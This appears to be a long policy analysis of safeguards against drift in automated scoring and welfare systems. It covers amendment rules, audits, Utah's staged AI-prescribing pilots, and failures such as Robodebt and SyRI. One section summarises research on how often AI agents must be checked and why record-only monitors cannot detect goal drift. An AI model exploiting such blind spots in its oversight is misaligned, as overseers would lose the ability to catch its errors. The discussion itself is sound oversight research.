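Research on national constitutions suggests that rules that are too hard to change may not last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that the typical constitution since 1789 had lasted only about 19 years, and that those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. When people can't adjust a constitution, they may replace it. Ginsburg and Melton later reported that a country's past rate of amendment predicted new amendments better than the difficulty of its procedure did, so the formal procedure may matter less than it seems. These are correlations between very different countries, and a scoring formula needs far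 more frequent changes than a constitution. They still suggest entrenching only a few things, such as the goal, the kinds of conduct the system may score and the amendment procedure itself, while keeping details like the emission factor for a diesel bus easy to change.

A waiting period is a milder form of entrenchment. It gives residents time to notice a change before it affects them, but it also delays repairs. In the gaming model, the best response to the cheating app raised welfare by 1.6 per commuter, so commuters lose that gain in each period of delay. A council could let the operator cut or suspend a reward at once, with the cut lapsing after 60 days unless the council confirms it. The time limit matters because cutting one reward raises the relative value of all the others, so an operator could use emergency cuts to make policy.

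### What happens when two bodies disagree

Requiring two bodies to agree can protect either the rule or the operator, depending on what happens when they don't agree. In the earlier example, two chambers agreed to deduct 45 points for a car trip, but the agency could deduct 55 because one chamber preferred that figure and would block any correction.

Suppose instead that the deduction stays at 45 unless both chambers approve a change in advance. The chamber that wants 40 will refuse any increase, and the other will refuse any decrease, so the agency can't change it. Two-body approval therefore prevents rule drift if it applies to the operator's changes before they take effect, but makes drift harder to undo if it applies only to reversing them. The drawback of advance approval is that the deduction stays at 45 even if electric cars make a lower figure sensible, unless both chambers come to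 agree.

### Expiry dates and version logs

An expiry date ends the scheme unless someone renews it. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, and about three dozen US states soon had laws that closed agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. The reviews took a lot of work and seldom led legislatures to close an important agency. By 1990, according to Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset*, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

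Renewal can also become a formality. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. An expiry date guarantees an occasion for review, but the review may not be serious. Nor does it prevent earlier changes: Chinese authorities replaced a two-year list of penalties after one year. The council would also need to decide beforehand what happens to people's points and penalties if a scoring system ends.

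A public version log records every change to the formula, with its date, its reasons and who approved it. It should cover quotas, emission factors and the version of any language model that makes decisions, because a supplier can change what a system rewards without changing the city's rules. The log reveals rule drift only if it is complete, so someone must compare it with the scores people receive. If an unlogged change altered 2% of all scores, an auditor who recalculates 200 randomly chosen ones has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. A version log cannot reveal conduct drift, which happens without a version change.

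### Living constitutions

A proposal from November 2026 tries to make a document easy to revise without making it easy to capture. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, write about the constitutions that developers use to train language models, and take a Danish national model as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee with real authority would decide. Each provision would have one of three labels:

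- *Settled*: deliberation has produced a text without serious objections.
- *Contested*: people still disagree after informed discussion. The document then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- *Underdetermined*: the document deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the laws of two countries conflict, and those who use the model settle it in context.

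Whoever wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and that it divides groups of people and not just individuals. The committee reconsiders contested provisions at each scheduled review and can replace the main version with a minority version. The committee must draft the minority versions itself, so that the losing side doesn't get a worse text.

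For a scoring system, the main benefit is the written record of who lost on each weight. An auditor can see from it if the same district has lost on every weight for ten years. The record also helps a little against value drift, because it preserves the objections people had before living under the scores.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 seats, and citizens chosen by lot hold the rest. In each of 100 rounds, 2% of the citizens propose a provision. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, but nobody can be certain which. Honest citizens propose harmful provisions 5% of the time, while citizens acting in bad faith in a "capture" attack do so 90% of the time. Honest committee members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, and dishonest ones vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal needs half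 the votes to pass.

A run passes the stability test if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless, and the process counts as robust if at least 95% of runs pass. The process was robust to capture with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith. The limit was 80% for a "dilution" attack, in which bad actors challenge every provision they review, and 65% for a mixture of the two attacks.

The paper's main result is that the process withstands bad faith among half the citizens if 75% of the committee acts in good faith. These figures match in the standard committee of 50, where all 25 developers are honest by assumption and so are about half of the 25 citizens, which makes 37 or 38 honest members.

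The results get worse quickly below that share. When 60% of citizens act in bad faith, about 70% of the committee is still honest and 98% of what it adopts in the typical run is harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs fail. The lottery takes place only once, so a run that starts with an unlucky committee keeps it. The voting rule explains the sharp decline. With these error rates, harmful proposals get 25 votes on average once bad actors hold about 22 seats. When every citizen acts in bad faith, bad actors hold 25 seats and only 2% of what the committee adopts is harmless.

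In the simulation, giving developers 75% of the seats kept the results close to perfect however many citizens acted in bad faith. When developers held 25% and at least three-quarters of citizens attacked by a mixture of methods, the typical result was zero. But a developer majority protects the results only because the simulation assumes that developers are always honest. In a scoring system, the developers correspond to the operator, whose drift the committee is supposed to prevent, so a committee packed with the operator's staff would be useless in a real city even though it would be stable in the simulation.

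The simulation also leaves out coordination among bad actors, although real lobbies do coordinate. A fifth of newly settled provisions become "core", and nobody can review them again, so any harmful provision among them is permanent.

The committee can handle 20 items a round, and new proposals alone come to 20, so challenges pile up even when everyone acts in good faith. With no bad actors, 465 items were still waiting at the end and 77% of harmless proposals had got in. Under dilution, averaged over all levels of bad faith, 2,737 items were waiting and only 40% of harmless proposals had got in. A city that opens its formula to public challenge will need enough staff to answer the challenges, or a few hundred persistent complainants could stop it from correcting anything.

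### Measuring what the system does not reward

Besides amendment rules, a council needs evidence from outside the scheme to tell when its formula has stopped working, and the best source is a population that the system doesn't score. Mexico created one for Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families to send their children to school and attend clinics. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random started in 1998, and the other 186 waited until about the end of 1999. The economist Paul Schultz compared the two groups and found that the payments had raised school enrolment, most of all among girls who had just finished primary school.

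A comparison group can also reveal value drift. Suppose satisfaction with the buses rises from 60% to 75% in districts with a travel scheme and from 60% to 62% in districts without one, while the buses in both are as late as before. The scheme seems to have added 13 percentage points of satisfaction without improving the service, which suggests that people have come to expect less. Making the objective uninfluenceable wouldn't have prevented this.

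The main drawback of a comparison group is that people are treated unequally, since some go without the rewards or escape the penalties. The comparison also weakens if commuters travel between districts, or if excluded residents hear about the scheme and change their habits. Governments also tend to give up comparison groups, as Mexico did when the waiting villages joined, and a system that covers a whole country from the first day never has one.

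A cheaper check is to add a second measure of the goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. In the early 1990s, Kentucky paid bonuses to schools that raised their scores on a state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared these scores with results from a national test that had no consequences for the schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and barely changed on the national one. The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A city could compare the car trips its app records with the counts from traffic counters in the road.

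The council could then set a threshold in advance for suspending rewards, such as the score rising more than twice as fast as the outside measure. Setting it in advance matters because few officials will want to stop a scheme whose scores look excellent. Some alarms will be false, since a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. The threshold also gives the operator a reason to influence the outside measure, so a separate body should collect it.

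### How often to check

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far apart such checks can be for an AI system that carries out a long series of tasks. It first shows that if two runs leave identical records but only one of them has drifted, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Lahti's app had this problem, because a resident who honestly corrected a misidentified bus trip left the same entry as one who relabelled a car trip as a bus ride. A ticket inspector's list might have helped to tell them apart, but adding more software to study the entries would not have.

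They also prove that no general procedure can take any program and decide whether it will keep its goal forever. Checks must therefore continue while the system runs. Their formula for the spacing assumes that each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that all the earlier steps were. A series of *L* steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. If the designers want that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest permissible series is

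*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, *L*\* is 13, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. That target is low, since it lets nearly half of the series contain an error before anyone checks. Raising it to 0.9 cuts the interval from 13 steps to 2. More reliable steps have the opposite effect, and with *p* at 0.99 and *τ* at 0.5, the interval is 68.

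The result also depends on how well the checkers do their job. Take an example with 100 steps and a check after every 13, which makes eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with a probability of 99% and never spoils correct work, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If the checkers correct only 80% of errors, that maximum rises to about 56%. The 80% rate may be closer to ordinary practice. Li and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

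Only part of this carries over to societies. The argument about identical records still applies, because it doesn't depend on what kind of system left them. A city could treat each monthly update of its formula as a step and, with *p* at 0.95, would need a review at least every 13 months, but it couldn't estimate *p* well because it makes few updates and each takes a long time to show its effects. *p* would also change over time, because people keep learning to game the formula and a new app can make every later month less reliable. Drift also tends to be gradual, whereas the model counts each step as right or wrong.

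A coding agent's overseers can often restore an earlier version of its work, but a city that discovers an error after 13 months can restore its scoring formula but not the tenancy someone lost because of her score. Li and colleagues call for checks before irreversible actions, whatever the interval between regular checks. They also leave decisions about policy goals to the authorised body and say their framework doesn't cover the legitimacy of that body's standard. Their formula for the interval is therefore most useful for showing how much more often a council must check if it wants 90% confidence instead of 50%, and 13 months shouldn't become an official interval.

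### Review that loosens in stages

Human review can start strict and relax as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's system, which prescribes acne creams to adults without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

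The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes reviews that start strict and become less frequent. Two independent doctors approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and a monthly audit covers at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. To advance, a system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse. A severe injury or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and immediately returns the system to full review.

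Time alone therefore doesn't loosen the review, and one serious event can tighten it again. The number of cases matters as much as the 95% threshold. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, but only about a 4% chance over 500.

Utah's rules put a stronger check on starting a pilot than on amending it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't authorise a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. But both the office and the licensing division belong to the state's Department of Commerce. In an earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend the company's plan in writing after consulting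 the division, without needing its agreement.

So far, the known changes to that agreement have made it stricter. At first the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. However, the office and the company also agreed to collect data on safety first and on economic and health benefits later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Starting with safety is sensible, but it delays measuring the benefits the pilot is meant to produce.

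The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that the board's role is advisory and that the state's AI policy office can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet its safety benchmarks. The board has since set up a group that meets the office regularly to discuss proposals, so it can influence the next agreement, but it still can't stop the current one.

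Each agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, and the office can grant two extensions of 12 months each. A city could copy this limit, the gates between stages and the automatic return to full review. But it would learn less from the early stages, because a doctor can judge an acne prescription within minutes, while a city may need years to see how a score changes people's lives. Some effects also appear only at scale. For example, people have little reason to write a cheating app for a scheme with 100 users.

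### Limiting what the objective can do

Other safeguards reduce the damage when the amendment rules and checks have failed. One is to keep several separate scores instead of one. In the bank example, each point of difference between two groups created another 0.2 points, and the gap levelled off at 1.25 times its original size. Suppose five areas of life each have such a score, and each point of difference in one area also adds 0.2 points to the gap in each of the others. Every area then receives 0.2 from itself and 0.2 from each of the other four, for a total of 1, so the gaps never stop growing. The numbers are made up, but they show that connecting harmless loops can make them dangerous.

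Cristianini and Scantamburlo raise this concern about linked data in general. If someone's chance of getting a job depended on what she buys or reads, the link would create an interaction that nobody has studied. Storing the data separately isn't enough to prevent this. Estonia, which doesn't score its citizens, keeps public records in many databases, but services can combine them through an identity number and a shared exchange platform. Private decisions can also link scores, as when employers and landlords ask for a credit report. Separation therefore needs a rule about who may use each score and for what. Such a rule makes the system somewhat less convenient, and it prevents a city from letting good conduct in one area make up for bad conduct in another.

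Capping the reward limits what people can gain by cheating. In the gaming model, capping the reward at 0.4 instead of 1 would lower net welfare from 0.375 to 0.3 when gaming is hard, but raise it from −1.5 to 0 when gaming is easy. The cap prevents this loss even if the city doesn't notice the cheating app. It also gives the system less power to reshape people's values. But small rewards may not change people's behavior, and the official cap doesn't help if a landlord turns away everyone with a low score.

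A council can also tell the operator to stop raising the proxy once it reaches a set limit. The theorem on omitted attributes assumes that the machine raises its proxy as high as it can. In the recommender example, doing so cut the total value from its peak of 20 to 14.1. The ideal limit on revenue plus engagement was 10, but even a limit of 12 would have kept the total at about 19.5. An approximate limit is therefore much better than none, though it becomes outdated as conditions change. It also does little when residents compete for places in the top 10%, because the residents themselves then push the proxy up.

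Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to limit optimisation without specifying how much is enough. The operator takes the options that trusted planners would ordinarily consider, ranks them by the official objective, and picks at random from the best tenth. However misleading the objective is, this causes at most ten times as much hidden harm on average as the planners' ordinary options would. The guarantee is loose, and it depends on those options being reasonably safe. But the method keeps the operator from automatically choosing an extreme option that scores best only because it exploits a flaw in the objective.

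### Publishing the formula

Publishing the formula helps people catch rule drift but can speed up conduct drift. Once residents know that a bus ride earns more than a walk, some will ride one stop instead of walking. If the formula is secret, residents can't tell whether the operator has changed it or whether they were treated correctly. Consultants and frequent users also tend to work out a secret formula before ordinary people do.

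The US tax service avoids part of the dilemma by publishing its rules but keeping secret the formula that selects returns for audit. A travel scheme could likewise publish its entire tariff but conceal which trips its inspectors will check. If inspectors check 2% of trips and always recognise a fake, faking a trip worth 10 cents loses money on average once the penalty exceeds €4.90. Large penalties would hurt people whose phones recorded a trip wrongly, so the scheme would need a good way to correct errors.

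This doesn't help when people exploit the formula without breaking any rule, as the law school deans did when they moved scholarships to students with high marks. A better proxy would help, because if the formula rewards what the council wants, people who study it and respond are doing what the council hoped. An operator that insists on secrecy because people would otherwise raise their scores too easily is admitting that its proxy is poor. Transparent scores worked better than opaque ones in the Munich experiment, but that can't settle whether the formula should be secret, because players saw only hints about it and had little opportunity to fake anything.

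Where some secrecy is justified, the operator could give the full formula to an independent auditor and publish old weights once it has replaced them. The auditor would have to be free to report publicly. Residents would still need enough detail to dispute their own scores, and a court may require the operator to provide it. As Cofone and Strandburg argued, the operator shouldn't decide alone what to keep secret.

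No safeguard covers all three kinds of drift by itself, and several make one kind worse while limiting another.

| Safeguard | Conduct drift | Value drift | Rule drift | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority or delay | Can prolong it | No direct effect | Slows it | Blocks needed corrections |
| Advance approval by two bodies | Can prolong it | No direct effect | Blocks it | Deadlock, or bodies that aren't independent |
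| Expiry date and scheduled review | Limits it | Limited help, since voters may have adapted | Limits it | Routine renewal |
| Version log with recalculated scores | No effect | No effect | Detects it | Incomplete log |
| Recorded minority positions | No effect | Preserves earlier views | Helps reveal capture | Too many challenges to process |
| Comparison group | Detects it | Detects it | Detects effects, not causes | Spillovers, or everyone joins |
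| Unrewarded measure with a threshold | Detects and halts it | Little effect | Detects some effects | False alarms, or a new target |
| Spaced outside checks | Detects it | Only if the standard comes from outside the system's influence | Detects it | Weak checkers or irreversible harm |
| Staged review | Limits early harm | Little effect | Limits early harm | Small samples and effects that appear only at scale |
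| Separate scores | Contains it | Contains it | Limits the reach of one edit | Other people combine the scores |
| Capped rewards and limited optimisation | Limits it | Limits it | Limits it if the operator can't change the cap | Weak incentives or an outdated cap |
| Published formula | Can speed it up | No direct effect | Exposes it | Legal gaming of a poor proxy |

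## Have courts, audits and appeals stopped harmful systems in practice?

Most welfare agencies already had outside audits and independent appeals when they began to automate their decisions. None of these agencies scored a whole society, but each applied one rule to thousands of people. Their record shows that such safeguards can take a long time to stop a harmful rule, and that officials can get around them.

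### Robodebt

Australia's government introduced the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits and save money. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The problem was a calculation called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the scheme took her income from tax records and spread it evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$20,800, which averages to A$800 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$800 every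 fortnight.

She then had to disprove the debt. If she didn't send enough information to explain the difference, she owed the money, and officials could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, many more than the planners had assumed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, used thousands of internal documents to reconstruct warnings that began before the scheme did. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out the sequence. The Department of Social Services made policy, and the Department of Human Services ran the payments. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

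The operator removed the mention of averaging from its proposal but kept the practice. In the version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015, it promised not to change how officials assessed income. This was rule drift, because Parliament's law still required fortnightly income and the operator used averages instead. Ministers approved the proposal, but its wording hid the change from any minister who didn't already know about it.

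By early 2017 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the government had several chances to stop it. An acting head of the operating department asked for legal advice on averaging, but the permanent head had staff abandon the work. The permanent head also decided not to receive a critical report written by the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, asked for the scheme's legal basis. The policy department first withheld its 2014 advice. It later sent that advice with a newer opinion that contradicted it, and falsely said the operating department had dealt with its concerns.

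The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, but ministers and officials cited it as an endorsement. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". A failed audit can therefore be worse than none, because the operator can use it to answer later critics.

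Meanwhile, people were winning appeals. On 8 March 2017, Administrative Appeals Tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from actual pay records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, and the department accepted the result in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients and even other tribunal members had little chance of hearing about the decision. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the issue public.

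Litigation finally ended the scheme. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission saw this as part of a strategy to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. Government lawyers had advised in March that Masterton had good prospects, but the department took five months to prepare a request for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. His opinion that the practice was unlawful arrived on 24 September, and the responsible minister learned of it on 29 October. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based only on averaging, and the government conceded Amato's case later that month.

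Most of the reviews came during the delay after early 2017, by which time the Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews under the version that ran before then and 928,751, about 81% of the total, under the two later versions.

The scheme also lost money, so there was good reason to stop it on budgetary grounds alone. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion but saved about A$406 million, while running the scheme and winding it up cost A$971 million.

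Compensation took longer still. In 2021 the government settled a class action for A$112 million, on top of refunding the money it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that senior officials knew it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published documents that the government had not disclosed in the case. In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one worth up to a further A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment. The last assessed claims should be paid by July 2028, almost nine years after the averaging stopped.

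The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (March 2026) names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled the policy department in 2015 and the other the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators can't be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It noted that the government had since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. In 2023 the government also promised a legal framework for automated decisions, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for one (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

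### The Dutch benefits scandal

Robodebt's victims usually won if they reached a tribunal that examined the income averaging behind their debts. In the Netherlands, many parents appealed and lost because the courts agreed with the operator.

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their costs later. To stop fraud, it applied an all-or-nothing rule to parents who couldn't account for every payment. For example, a parent who received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this reading of the law for years. Some lower-court judges ruled for parents, but the Council overturned their rulings.

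From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model that learned from earlier cases and sent high-scoring applications to staff for checking. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory and unlawful, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million. But officials and courts set the repayments, so even a perfectly fair model would have left the penalty just as harsh, though spread more evenly.

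In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose benefits the office had stopped, and recommended compensation. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing interpretation of the law and said that the law allowed proportionate repayment.

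A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, and some were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

A final court of appeal makes the law consistent, which is usually a benefit, but it can also spread a mistake to every case. The Council of State could correct the rule for everyone at once, and eventually did, but until then each judgment upholding it gave officials more reason to keep applying it.

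### The SyRI judgment

A court stopped another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), without waiting for individual appeals. SyRI let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Investigators then decided whether to look more closely.

The Dutch data protection regulator and the advisory arm of the Council of State raised privacy concerns before the SyRI rules took effect in 2014, but the government went ahead. Several towns used SyRI, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2018 a group of civil society organisations and two well-known writers sued the state. They challenged the law itself, so their case did not depend on finding someone with a wrong risk report, which the government could have quietly corrected.

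The District Court of The Hague ruled for the claimants on 5 February 2020, about six years after the early warnings. It accepted that the state could legitimately fight fraud and use new technology to do so. But the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people whose data it used could check how it worked. The court held that the law didn't strike a fair balance between fraud control and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The law therefore had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

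Nobody has shown that SyRI ruined families on a large scale, as the benefits scandal did. The court stopped it because outsiders could not check whether it was working properly, which makes the case a rare example of a remedy that did not depend on proof of widespread harm. In 2024, however, the Dutch parliament passed another law that lets certain public and private bodies share and analyse data together. It has more safeguards than SyRI, but critics call it "Super SyRI".

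### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. If an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Claimants who didn't reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any official looking at the case.

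MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a quarter's wages over all the weeks in the quarter. Its penalties were much harsher than Robodebt's. A person found to have committed fraud usually had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest.

Robert Charette reported the results of the state's later reviews in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The software had decided 40,195 fraud cases without staff involvement, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups contained different kinds of cases, so we can't credit the staff with the whole difference. But a 44% error rate shows that involving staff somewhere in the process doesn't make it reliable.

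Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that summer the agency stopped the fully automatic findings, which had run for nearly two years. The state's Auditor General published critical reports in 2016, after most of the damage had been done. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

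### Two systems that ended early

Scandals are a biased sample, because systems that get corrected quickly rarely lead to a public inquiry. Two cases help to balance it.

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams. To keep grades comparable between years, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted teachers' predictions to match each school's past results. The algorithm lowered about 39% of A-level grades. Students received their grades on 13 August, and after protests the government reverted to the teachers' predictions on 17 August.

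Students could see the problem at once because they all got their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers expected. There were also many victims, and most had parents who could vote. Robodebt recipients, by contrast, each got a letter alone and might reasonably have thought they had made a mistake. The reversal for students was quick but imprecise, since teachers' grades were generous and the government gave up on keeping results comparable with earlier years.

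Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications staff should investigate, before it went into general use. *MIT Technology Review*, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the city's tests in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 pilot on about 1,600 real applications, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often instead. It also selected more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding cases worth investigating. The city cancelled the project in November 2023, after spending around €500,000 on it.

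Robodebt's operator also ran a pilot that got a bad result, but a senior manager stopped the report from going to the head of the department. In Amsterdam, the results reached elected politicians who had not promised anyone savings from the model. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the beginning, which gave the politicians another reason to look at the results carefully.

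| System | People affected | Clear warnings | Main failure | What ended it | Time from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Late 2014 | Officials hid legal advice and did not apply rulings to other cases | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's opinion | 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Around 40,000 recognised parents | 2017 at the latest | The highest court upheld the rule | Public pressure and a change in the court's view | At least 2 years |
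| SyRI | Residents of a few areas | 2014 | The government overrode its advisers | A challenge to the law itself | About 6 years |
| MiDAS | Over 40,000 fully automatic cases | April 2015 at the latest | Notices did not reach people | The agency, after a lawsuit | A few months |
| English exam grades | 39% of A-level grades | August 2020 at the latest | The regulator relied on schools' past results | Public protest | 4 days |
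| Smart Check | About 1,600 applications in a pilot | 2023 | The model stayed biased | The city, after its own test | Months |

The dates of the warnings aren't strictly comparable, because inquiries have searched some governments' files much more thoroughly than others'. We know about the early internal warnings in the Robodebt and Dutch files partly because someone with legal powers looked for them.

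### Why individual appeals seldom change the rule

In an appeal, a tribunal decides whether one decision was right. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, the rule can keep producing wrong decisions for everyone who doesn't appeal. If one in every hundred people who paid a Robodebt had appealed, all of them had won, and their debts were typical, the government would have returned about A$7.5 million and kept A$743 million. An agency under pressure to save money could regard those refunds as a minor running cost.

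People who appeal are also unusual because they have kept their payslips, can follow official letters and believe they might win. Those with the weakest records are the most likely to accept a false debt. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

A tribunal ruling may still be useful if the agency treats it as evidence about the rule it applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four large Australian agencies used tribunal rulings in this way after Robodebt. It found good practice in particular teams, but none of the agencies had published a commitment to learn from the rulings. Some left them to in-house lawyers, so the people who made the original decisions might never see them.

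According to the same report, the tribunal cast doubt on another of the policy department's methods for calculating debts in August 2024. In October the department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law. It may have been entitled to do so, since a tribunal ruling normally binds an agency only in the case at hand, and its reading might have been right. But its decision again left the method in place for people who had not appealed.

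Under a better rule, if a tribunal found a general method unlawful, the agency would have to appeal within a fixed time or stop using the method until a court had decided. With a three-month limit, the March 2017 ruling would have forced that choice on averaging by June 2017, almost two and a half years before averaging stopped. The drawback is that one mistaken tribunal member could briefly halt a useful programme. A court could reduce that risk by letting the agency continue during the appeal, provided the agency collects no disputed money.

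Tribunals would also have to publish such rulings, and agencies should not be able to avoid them by settling with each person who sues. Group actions help with both problems. The organisations that challenged SyRI had no debts, so the state could not end their case by cancelling them, and the Robodebt class action covered people who would not have gone to court alone.

### Why the operator's own review failed

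Robodebt's operator had lawyers, auditors and frontline staff who spotted the error. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The people who received this information had strong reasons not to act on it.

The government's budget already counted the scheme's promised savings. Stopping the scheme would have left a gap, and the officials who had proposed it would have had to explain that gap. Their lawyers knew what senior managers wanted to hear. Several pieces of legal advice remained drafts, which made it easier for officials to say they had never received a final answer. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the policy department a draft opinion on averaging that officials recognised as highly problematic. The department paid for the draft but never had the firm finalise it.

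Changing the head of the department did not solve this. Renée Leon, who took over in late 2017, had played no part in designing the scheme. When she saw a critical tribunal ruling, she asked whether the department had made an error, and the chief lawyer said no. An honest answer would have exposed the lawyer's own failure to warn anyone the year before. In 2019 Leon persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a new report, telling him that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain".

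Dividing responsibility between the two departments made matters worse. The policy department had formal authority over benefits law, but the operator had much of the real authority because it had the data and knew how the calculation worked. Each could assume that the other was responsible for checking. Requiring approval from two bodies works as a safeguard only if both have the same facts.

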